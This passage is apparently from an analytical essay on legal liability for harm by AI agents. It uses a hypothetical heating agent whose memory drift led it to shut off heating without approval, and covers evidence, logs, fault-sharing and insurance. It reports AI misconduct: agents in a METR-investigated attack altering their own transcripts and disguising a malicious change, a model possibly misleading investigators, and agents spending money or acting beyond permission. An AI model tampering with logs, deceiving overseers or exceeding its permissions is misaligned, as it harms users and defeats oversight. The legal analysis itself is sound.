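Strict liability would close much of that gap, but its supporters disagree on when it should apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the existing law of negligence and unfair business practices is flexible enough to cover many new situations, but still recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter rules on advanced AI, proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. Neither proposal would cover smaller property losses, such as the €40,000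 of water-damaged furniture.

The institute's reasons apply more widely than its proposal. It argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's labs, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. In a companion summary, the Future of Life Institute adds that those firms have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Their limited control is a good reason not to let a developer escape liability through its contracts, but a weaker reason to excuse the heating vendor, which designed the memory software and could have fixed it.

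Strict liability also affects how companies behave after they have taken every precaution the law of negligence requires. In the earlier example, a temporary rule that agents must ask before any shut-off would cut the expected loss across 5,000 buildings from €40,000 to €4,000. Under negligence law, a vendor that imposed the rule would owe nothing for the remaining floods, so the tenants would bear them. Under strict liability, the vendor would pay, which gives it a reason to look for a cheap way of preventing those floods too. It could also spread the cost:

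- €4,000 ÷ 5,000 buildings = €0.80 per building

Opponents worry about how such liability would affect the industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. At Hawley's hearing in September 2026, Republican Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. The bill's sponsors, however, argue in its findings, reproduced on congress.wiki, that product liability would give developers the certainty to continue innovating. Bexis objects that Congress would be legislating on the basis of allegations about chatbots, because no court had yet decided whether the chatbots' makers were liable.

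An extra 80 cents per building would not stop anyone from selling heating agents. The objection is more serious for rare disasters that could bankrupt a company, and for developers that give models away, who have no customers to charge and can't recall the copies.

Opponents also point out that users control much of the risk. The user decides whether an agent looks after one bungalow or a thousand flats, what it may do without asking, and how closely to watch it. If the developer always pays, it pays for choices it mostly can't see, and the user has less reason to be careful. This is a reason to make careless users pay part of the loss, but it doesn't justify leaving the tenant, who controlled none of the risk, without compensation.

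### What slow harm changes

The argument about proof becomes stronger when harm builds up slowly. Someone harmed by one bad answer has only that answer to examine, while the tenant has to find carelessness somewhere in 52 days of remarks, notes and updates. Under strict liability, the tenant would still have to show that the agent caused the flood, and under product liability, that it was defective. But the tenant would not have to show which employee should have acted sooner.

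Short tests can miss faults that cause harm slowly, so it is also more important that somebody looks for them. Negligence law can discourage a vendor from looking. Under strict liability, the vendor pays for the floods whether it looked or not, so finding a fault early saves it money. The vendor can also compare thousands of agents, whereas the manager sees only one and may mistake its odd behaviour for a quirk of the building. This argument for strict liability applies more strongly to the vendor than to the developer, which may never see the agents' memories.

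The argument about users' control also gets stronger over time. A new agent is almost entirely the work of the companies that made it, but after seven weeks its behaviour depends partly on what its user has said, praised and ignored. Two buildings could start with identical agents and have very different ones by spring. How much this should count against a user depends on what the user could see. A manager who regularly reads and edits the agent's notes has much more control over it than one who can't see them.

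Liability could also discourage innovation, because a vendor that has to pay for harm that builds up slowly might protect itself by selling only agents that forget everything at the end of each day. Those agents would be safer but much less useful. A better design would let permissions expire but keep harmless facts, such as which radiators are noisy. Strict liability would encourage that design if the design cost the vendor less than paying for floods and customers preferred it to an agent that forgets everything.

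## What can be proved when the records are missing, altered or too long to read?

Even under strict liability, most of the evidence the tenant needs is in records that the vendor holds and the tenant has never seen. If those records are missing or wrong, a liability rule that favors the tenant is of little use.

### What a full record contains

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what an investigator needs by starting from the possible causes. The cause may lie in the system itself, such as its training or standing instructions. It may lie in the circumstances, such as an unclear task or a faulty tool. Or the agent may have misread the situation or acted on it badly. To test these possibilities, an investigator needs three kinds of information:

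- **Activity logs:** the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with times.
- **System documentation and access:** versions, settings and a history of changes, and in serious cases access to the model itself.
- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent did with it, and the tool's state before and after.

The history of changes matters because several changes can cause a problem together. After an update in April 2025 made the model GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that the cause may have been a combination of several changes that "had looked beneficial individually".

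The list suits a single incident better than a slow one. It includes stored data and the state of tools, but it has no separate entry for the history of an agent's memory, which is the record that would matter most after weeks of drift. In the heating case, an investigator would want the following:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The manager's messages, word for word | What the manager permitted on day 9 |
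| Every version of the memory, with dates and the source of each note | When "small thermostat changes" became "heating changes", and whether anyone edited the notes |
| Summaries made when the software shortened the context | Whether the instruction to ask first was still there on day 52 |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent had seen the frost forecast and knew the tenant was away |
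| Requests for approval and the answers | Whether the agent asked before either shut-off |
| Model and software versions | Whether the fault was there at the start or came with an update |
| Reports as the manager saw them, and whether the manager opened them | What the manager could have known on day 34 |

The manager's messages and the memory versions would mostly settle who widened the permission. For day 41, an investigator would need the vendor's emails and fault reports.

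### Records that expire

In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If the heating vendor deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would disappear in this order:

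| Record | Made on | Deleted on |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's permission | Day 9 | Day 39 |
| The last of the five notes being written | Day 20 | Day 50 |
| The report of the first shut-off | Day 34 | Day 64 |
| The second shut-off | Day 52 | Day 82 |

By the day of the flood, the vendor would still have the five notes in the memory file, but no record of where they came from. If the tenant's lawyer wrote on day 70 asking the vendor to preserve its records, only the record of the shut-off would be left. A fixed retention limit is especially bad when harm builds slowly, because the oldest records, which explain how the trouble started, are deleted first.

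Other records are lost because the software overwrites them. When an agent edits its memory file in place, only the latest wording remains. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could not say when some lines in the agent's character file had appeared. A dated copy of each version would have shown this.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. They recommend a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. Controlling the heating in other people's homes in winter should probably count too. Vendors should also keep a user's message granting a permission until the agent can no longer act on that permission, which would help with harm that builds up slowly.

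### Records too long to read

METR had the opposite problem with its 1,300 or so transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, many of which were millions of tokens long. Suppose they averaged just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need:

- 1,300 × 750,000 ÷ 250 = 3.9 million minutes, or 65,000 hours

That is more than thirty years of full-time work, and METR's team had six days at OpenAI. The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

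Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how one of the attacking agents had submitted a malicious change under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models whose agents had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators, although they never caught it lying.

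METR believes that competent human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. But they would have needed years, so the realistic alternative to an unreliable reading was to leave almost all of the records unread.

Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on their message board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were precise enough to show how the attack grew, but they might not be for a negligence case, where it can matter whether a warning arrived before or after a decision.

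The heating agent's log would be much shorter. If the agent took 100 steps a day and each added 1,000 tokens, the log would contain about 3.9 million words and take about 260 hours to read. Nobody would need to read all of it if each note in the memory were linked to the message it came from. An expert could trace the note "no confirmation needed for heating changes" back to day 9 in an afternoon. An AI system can help find such passages, but a person should read the original text before a court relies on it.

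### Records that are false

Logs can also be wrong. METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent should therefore be unable to write to the log that investigators will use to judge it.

Companies can alter logs as well, so Yao's standard of care calls for tamper-evident records. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone rewrites the entry for day 9, the fingerprints of all later entries no longer match. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider, such as an insurer, should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint.

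This method protects an entry after the software has written it, but it doesn't ensure that the entry is true. If an agent writes "the manager waived approval", the preserved note proves only that the agent wrote it.

The best check on a log is a record from somebody else's system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face did its own analysis of the attack and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. In the heating case, the boiler's controller may have stored the time of the shut-off, and the manager's phone may still hold the message from day 9. The vendor doesn't control either record, so the tenant's lawyer should ask for both.

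### The Horizon convictions

The Post Office scandal in the United Kingdom shows what can happen when courts assume that a computer's records are right. Horizon, the accounting software used in Post Office branches, reported shortfalls that did not exist. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting based on its figures between 1999 and 2015. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing such convictions.

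Until 2000, a statute for England and Wales restricted the use of computer evidence in criminal trials. Parliament repealed the restriction after the Post Office complained that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. The Law Gazette explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence of faults was inside the Post Office's Horizon system, which the subpostmaster could not examine.

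In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice attributed the convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", which a different presumption would not have prevented. That is partly right, since no rule of evidence stops people from hiding documents. But if the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had to look into the faults, and hiding them would have been harder.

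Reform has been slow. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, but withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. He also asked whether the rules for civil cases, such as the tenant's, would change. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a computer's output "without having proper access to the system" behind it.

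In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft on evidence from computer systems and sent it to ministers to discuss with those peers. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. This worry is fair because most criminal cases now involve a phone or a camera. The committee signed amended rules in June, but the minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), do not mention computer evidence. The draft was about procedure in any case, so the presumption that a computer was working remains.

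American rule-makers have also put off a decision on proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony when no expert presents it. The rule could cover an AI system's summary of a 52-day log. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommends studying the rule further instead of adopting it.

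### Who must keep logs, and for how long

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

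These duties would probably not apply to the heating agent even then. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in supplying heating, but only in critical infrastructure, such as a network that heats a whole district. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk.

For agents that are covered, keeping logs for six months is enough for a 52-day session but short for a lawsuit. Under the new product liability directive, a victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Article 12 also describes what logs should be useful for but, for most systems, doesn't list what they must contain, so a provider might comply without keeping old versions of the agent's memory.

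### Disclosure and presumptions

Directive 2024/2853 gives the tenant more direct help against the vendor. Under Article 9, a claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. To meet that test, the tenant might need little more than evidence of the burst pipes, the boiler's record of the shut-off and proof that the agent controlled the heating. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which would stop the vendor from simply handing over four million words.

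Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the tenant but tells courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks legally required logging.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

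If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume causation too. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

A vendor that has already deleted its logs may avoid the first presumption, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. It would still have trouble with the others; the tenant could argue, for example, that the shut-off was an obvious malfunction. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need the manager's messages to show that its agent was following the manager's instructions. The Directive therefore gives vendors a reason to keep good records even where the AI Act does not require them.

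None of this helps the tenant against the manager, who did not make the product. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made claims based on fault easier to prove.

### When the party with the logs has lost them

Courts have long been suspicious of people who fail to produce evidence they control. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to draw what lawyers call an adverse inference and assume the stones were of the finest quality.

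Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails and the loss harms the other side, the court can take measures to repair the harm. But the court can tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

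Routine deletion after 30 days, before anyone expects a claim, would therefore usually go unpunished. The tenant could argue that the vendor should have expected lawsuits from day 41, when it learned of the fault. Stopping deletion that day would have saved the record of the last note being written, but the manager's message from day 9 would have been deleted two days earlier.

Yao would go further than Rule 37(e) by treating missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design. Such logs could also justify an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. This approach suits slow harm better because the important records often disappear long before anyone thinks of suing. It could be unfair to a vendor that deleted logs at a customer's request, so a court should ask why the records are missing. A manager who ran the agent on their own computer and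 wiped its memory after the flood should face the same inference, because the manager, not the vendor, controlled the records.

### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is a weak excuse for agents that work mainly with text. Suppose the heating vendor saved the full context, at 100,000 tokens and four bytes per token, for each of the agent's 5,200 steps:

- 5,200 × 100,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 2 gigabytes per building

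At an assumed €0.02 per gigabyte a month, this would cost about four cents a month. Saving only the text that each step added would cut the cost by 99%. Agents that work from screenshots or video need far more space.

Privacy is a better objection to keeping detailed logs. The heating log shows when each tenant is away, which could help a burglar, and an agent that handles email would record messages from people who never agreed to use it. The longer a company keeps such logs, the more a thief or a curious employee can find in them. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the complete versions for investigators who need them. A vendor could also delete most of the daily detail after a few months and keep only permissions, approvals and changes to the memory. That would preserve the evidence about who allowed what, though an expert might no longer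 be able to replay the session.

### Who gets to investigate

Good logs are of limited use if only the company that made the agent can examine them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that the analysis of AI incidents is still "nascent" and that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself.

METR wants AI companies to track incidents of agent misbehavior and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations. The Decoder reports that these researchers would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

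METR's own work at OpenAI fell well short of that. OpenAI set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions, which left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. METR admits that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings.

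Although OpenAI could have refused, it invited the investigators back twice, and its initial selection of about 285 transcripts grew to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. The NTSB, by contrast, did not need the cruise line's permission to investigate the Royal Majesty, because American law lets it demand records and testimony.

An agency with similar powers over AI companies could find out why agents' permissions grow and tell every vendor. It probably wouldn't spend months on one flooded flat, and its conclusions might not be usable in court, just as American law keeps the NTSB's findings on the cause of an accident out of damages suits. The tenant would still depend on disclosure, which would help only if the vendor had kept the relevant records.

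## How should the loss be divided?

Suppose the records survive, and a court finds the vendor, the manager and the developer all liable for the flood. It assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 35% to the manager and 15% to the developer. These percentages are assumptions, and the developer's is probably too high, since nothing in the case shows that the developer was careless. On a loss of €40,000, the shares are €20,000, €14,000 and €6,000.

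If all three can pay, the tenant gets €40,000 under any of the usual rules. The choice of rule matters if the vendor has gone bankrupt, which could easily happen to a young company facing claims from many buildings at once.

### When the vendor can't pay

The percentages come from comparative fault, which also reduces a victim's award for their own carelessness. If the tenant had been 10% at fault for leaving a window open, they would recover €36,000. If the manager had spent €10,000 on repairs and sued the two companies, the manager's 35% share of the fault would cut the award to €6,500. Most American states go further and give nothing to a plaintiff who was mostly at fault.

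A separate rule decides who has to pay. Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share. With the vendor bankrupt, the tenant collects €14,000 from the manager and €6,000 from the developer, and loses the other €20,000.

Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect all €40,000 from either the manager or the developer. Whoever pays can then bring a contribution claim, which asks the other liable parties for their shares. The vendor's €20,000 still has to come from somebody, and some courts reallocate it between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, here 35 to 15:

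- manager: €40,000 × 35/50 = €28,000
- developer: €40,000 × 15/50 = €12,000

| | All three can pay | Vendor bankrupt, several-only | Vendor bankrupt, joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays | €20,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Manager pays | €14,000 | €14,000 | €28,000 |
| Developer pays | €6,000 | €6,000 | €12,000 |
| Tenant loses | €0 | €20,000 | €0 |

Without reallocation, how the loss is divided depends on whom the tenant sues. A developer that paid the full €40,000 and recovered only the manager's €14,000 would bear €26,000, although it was only 15% at fault.

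When a defendant is bankrupt, several-only liability leaves the victim to bear that defendant's share of the loss. Joint and several liability shifts it to the solvent defendants, which is hardest on one with a small share of its own. In *Barker v Corus*, Lord Hoffmann of the House of Lords described such a defendant as in effect "a guarantor" of those who are missing or bankrupt. He still thought this fair when the defendant had actually caused the harm, because someone else's part in it shouldn't reduce what the defendant owes the victim.

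That reasoning suits the tenant, who chose none of these companies. The manager chose the vendor and could have asked whether it was insured. The result is still harsh for the manager, who would pay €28,000 mainly for not questioning one line in a report.

Many legislatures have compromised. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as ruined furniture, but makes each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic losses such as distress. Some other states apply joint liability only to defendants above a certain share of the fault. With a 50% threshold, only the bankrupt vendor would be jointly liable, so the tenant would be no better off than under several-only liability.

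Joint and several liability has another advantage when the evidence is poor. Srinivasan points out that when harm arises between several companies' agents, a court has no basis for dividing fault without a record of what passed between the agents. Under several-only liability, the victim has to wait for that division and suffers if it is wrong. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect first and leaves the companies to argue about percentages.

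### A jury divides fault between a driver and a car

Juries have already had to compare a careless person with a machine the person was supposed to watch. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

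In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The jury could therefore blame both McGee for looking away and Tesla for making that easy. A tenant could likewise argue that the manager should have read the report and that the vendor should have made the shut-off stand out in it.

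McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its third, about $43 million. But the percentages divide only the compensation, and the jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed $243 million in total, even though it had the smaller share of the fault.

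It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing in most states. By the same rule, a manager with that share of the fault might recover nothing for damaged pipes, while the tenant could still recover from the vendor for the same flood.

The verdict has stood so far. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla argued McGee deserved all the blame, but in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

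Business groups, including a trade association of insurers, also support Tesla. In their brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), they argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. If the court accepts this argument against finding any defect, Tesla's share could fall to zero. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

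Even if the verdict stands, it does not make one third the standard share for the maker of an automated system. The jury compared one driver's lapse with one car's design in a crash that took seconds, but a jury in the heating case would have to compare a report overlooked on day 34 with a fix postponed on day 41.

### Can time set the shares?

Asbestos cases seem to offer a formula for harm that builds up, which is to divide it in proportion to exposure. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (Hull) Ltd* (2000), a marine fitter had breathed asbestos dust for 24 years, about half of that time while working for the defendant. His other employers were bankrupt or impossible to trace. The Court of Appeal held the defendant liable only for its own contribution to his asbestosis. The trial judge had reduced the damages by 25% instead of half, which was generous to the fitter, and the Court of Appeal did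 not change that figure.

*Barker* extended division by exposure to cases of mesothelioma, a disease that more asbestos makes more likely but not more severe. Lord Hoffmann treated the risk as the damage. He compared an employer to someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets and so has a better chance of winning than someone with a single ticket. He expected courts to divide the risk mainly by time, with some allowance for the intensity of exposure and the type of asbestos. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors*, an engineer estimated the dose of fibres instead of counting days. The six defendants together accounted for 46.9 of about 133 units, or 35.2%.

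Dividing by exposure can leave victims with very little. In one of the cases the House of Lords decided together with *Barker*, two bankrupt employers with bankrupt insurers accounted for 83.22% of the time a man had been exposed. If damages were divided by time alone, his family could have recovered less than 17% of them. As the UK Supreme Court later recounted, Parliament passed a statute within three months that restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma.

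The heating case would probably fall outside *Barker*'s rule anyway, because a replay may prove what caused the shut-off. The ordinary rule for a single, indivisible loss would then apply.

Time is also a poor measure of drift. The manager's permission stood for 43 days before the flood, and the vendor knew of the fault for 11. Dividing the loss between them by days gives:

- manager: 43 ÷ (43 + 11) ≈ 80%
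- vendor: 11 ÷ (43 + 11) ≈ 20%

Counting messages gives almost the opposite result. If the agent took 100 steps a day, the manager's remark on day 9 was one item in a log of about 5,200, so the manager's share would be about 0.02%. Neither figure is useful for deciding who ought to pay.

Dividing the loss by length of exposure works better for asbestos than for AI agents. One day in a dusty workshop adds about as much risk as the next, but an agent's days differ much more, because one summary can change its behaviour more than a month of ordinary work does.

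Time is a useful basis for dividing a loss that grows steadily, as in the earlier example of a tenant overcharged by €5 a week for 20 weeks. If the manager switches to another vendor after week 12 but carries over the faulty note, €60 of the loss arose in the first vendor's period and €40 in the second's. That split is only a starting point, because the second vendor may be able to blame the first for the note.

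For a sudden loss after a slow change, three other facts would be better guides:

- **Control over the memory.** The vendor designed the memory software and could update it in every building. The manager could delete notes, if the product displayed them. The developer could do neither.
- **Knowledge of the change.** From day 41, the vendor knew how its agents went wrong, though not that it had happened in this building. The manager had one line about an empty flat.
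- **The last real chance to stop it.** A chance is real only if the person knew enough to use it. The vendor had one for eleven days. The manager had a weaker one on day 34.

The last of these was once decisive in American courts, which let a careless plaintiff recover in full from a defendant who had the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident. Because this doctrine put the whole loss on one party and ignored everyone who had been careless earlier, most states dropped it when they adopted comparative fault. It is still useful as one factor among several.

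On these facts, the vendor's share should be the largest and the developer's should probably be below 15%. Small changes to the facts could reverse the order of the vendor and the manager. If the vendor had sent a clear warning on day 43 and the manager had ignored it, the manager might deserve the larger share. If the product had hidden its notes from the manager, the manager's share should fall well below 35%. A jury would not calculate these shares, and the degree-of-responsibility score would not produce them because it does not account for fault.

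### The European rules

The European Union's new product liability directive largely favours the victim. Under Article 12, companies liable under the Directive for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability. If the tenant sues the vendor, the vendor therefore owes the full €40,000, however careless the manager was. The vendor can later try to recover the manager's share under national law.

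A bankrupt vendor would still be a problem. The tenant could collect everything from the developer, but only if the developer's model was a defective component. Otherwise the tenant may have nobody left to sue except the manager, and would have to prove that the manager was negligent.

Victims can receive less compensation if they, or someone they are responsible for, were at fault. A pensioner might receive less, or nothing, if her agent floods the bungalow after she has dismissed several clear warnings. Users who are also the victims are therefore in a weaker position than the tenant, as in the Autopilot cases.

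Article 12 also protects small software firms. If a company of five people wrote the component that searches the agent's notes, the component was defective, and the vendor had agreed by contract not to pursue the company, the vendor must honour the agreement and absorb the loss. The rule does not reduce what the victim can claim. The developer of a leading model would be much too large to benefit from it.

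### Contracts that move the loss

A contract can undo the court's percentages. Suppose the vendor's terms limit what it owes the manager to a year's fees, say €1,200, and require the manager to repay whatever the vendor has to pay third parties because of the agent (an indemnity). Suppose also that all three parties can pay. If the tenant collects €40,000 from the vendor, the vendor can demand that amount from the manager, whose share rises from 35% to 100%.

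The limit on fees works in the other direction. If the tenant collects from the manager instead, the manager would normally recover €20,000 from the vendor and €6,000 from the developer. If the limit applies to this claim, the calculation changes:

- €40,000 − €1,200 − €6,000 = €32,800 left with the manager

Neither term binds the tenant, who signed nothing. Article 15 of the Directive stops companies from using a contract to limit their liability even to an injured person who did sign. The Article does not prevent businesses from moving the loss between themselves, though other laws sometimes do. English courts, for example, can strike out an unreasonable limit on liability for negligence in a supplier's standard terms.

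Such terms can be fair. A large property company might accept an indemnity in return for a lower price and insure itself against the risk. But a small manager rarely gets to negotiate, and the indemnity moves the cost away from the company that can repair the memory software. A vendor that expected its customers to pay for every flood would have had much less reason to repair it quickly from day 41. It would also be relying on customers to cover a loss of €40,000 that they might not be able to pay.

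### When does the time to sue begin?

The Directive's three-year limit for suing starts only when victims know, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. A tenant who comes home to a flooded flat knows about the damage at once, but might take months to learn that an agent controlled the heating, that its memory was faulty, and who supplied it.

The words "should reasonably have become aware" prevent the tenant from waiting indefinitely. If the vendor's fault is in the news in June, a court might decide that a tenant who already knew about the agent should have made the connection then.

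The starting date is less clear when the damage is gradual. Suppose an agent deletes a few of a user's private photos every week for two years. The Directive does not specify whether each deletion starts its own three-year period, so national courts would have to decide.

Claims also have a final deadline, normally ten years after the product reached the market or went into service, or 25 years if a personal injury is slow to appear. A vendor that launches an agent in 2027 and updates it every week could argue in 2038 that claims have expired, unless one of the updates was a substantial modification.

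Claims that depend on fault follow other rules. In England, a negligence claim over damaged property normally expires six years after the damage. If the victim could not have known the important facts, they have three years from the date when they could, up to a limit of 15 years after the careless act. Contract claims can expire sooner, because the six years run from the breach, even if nobody has noticed it. The time limit on the manager's claim that the vendor supplied faulty software could therefore start weeks before the flood. A defendant has two years from the judgment or settlement to claim contribution from the others, so a defendant sued at the last minute can still pursue them.

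### Insurance

All of these rules require somebody to work out who was liable, but insurance can pay the victim sooner. If the tenant has contents insurance, their insurer would probably pay first and then take over the claim against the manager, the vendor and the developer. Many tenants don't have contents insurance, and a policy may cover less than €40,000.

Governments could require companies that sell or use agents to carry liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. The insurer would then pay even if the vendor went bankrupt. Insurance could also improve safety if insurers charged less for agents that ask before a shut-off. In the earlier example, the vendor's delay created an expected loss of €8 per building, which would be cheap to insure.

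The difficulty is that agents can fail together. Burst pipes in one building normally tell an insurer little about the next, but 5,000 buildings with the same memory software share its faults. If a bad update before a cold week caused floods in 1% of them, the insurer would owe:

- 50 floods × €40,000 = €2 million

In 2026, insurers mostly did not treat such losses separately. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas calls this "silent AI" cover, in which an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes harm from AI and the insurer has not charged for the risk. Douglas cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI in this category. For example, a doctor's malpractice policy may cover a mistake made with AI, and a software company's professional or cyber policy may cover a faulty agent.

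Silent cover could help the tenant, since the manager's ordinary liability policy might pay for the flood. But nobody would know until the insurer accepted or disputed the claim. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. The figure does not show how large those losses were or how many involved agents.

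Insurers disagree about whether to exclude AI from their policies. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises the insurer Relm, told Douglas that insurers could adapt existing policies as they learn more, and that AI is too general a technology to exclude at first, as they did with cyber risks. But some insurers have prepared to exclude it, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

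Lior expects that insurers will settle the question only after a large loss. Not knowing which liability rules they are insuring against also makes this harder for them. Lior favours strict liability for now, with a return to negligence once AI has safety features equivalent to seat belts and airbags.

### Compensation funds and paying first

A compensation fund pays victims regardless of who was at fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the "net". The "stick" is ordinary liability, and the "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. Immunity might encourage a vendor to reveal a fault on day 41, but it would leave the tenant with nothing unless a fund paid.

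A fund is most useful when the victim has nobody to sue. Britain has one for people with mesothelioma who can't trace their employer or its insurer, and a levy on insurers pays for it. A similar fund could help people like Scott Shambaugh, who was harmed by an agent whose operator was anonymous. It could also cover losses too small for a lawsuit, as in Haykel's example of OpenAI's Operator agent spending $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

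A fund may charge careful and careless companies the same levy. The heating vendor would then gain little from an early fix, since its competitors would pay for most of the floods it caused. Charging companies more if they had worse loss records would reduce this problem, but somebody would again have to decide which company had caused which loss.

The third option is to make the vendor pay the tenant at once and then let it claim from the others. On the assumed shares, the vendor would pay €40,000 and claim €14,000 from the manager and €6,000 from the developer. Britain has a similar rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

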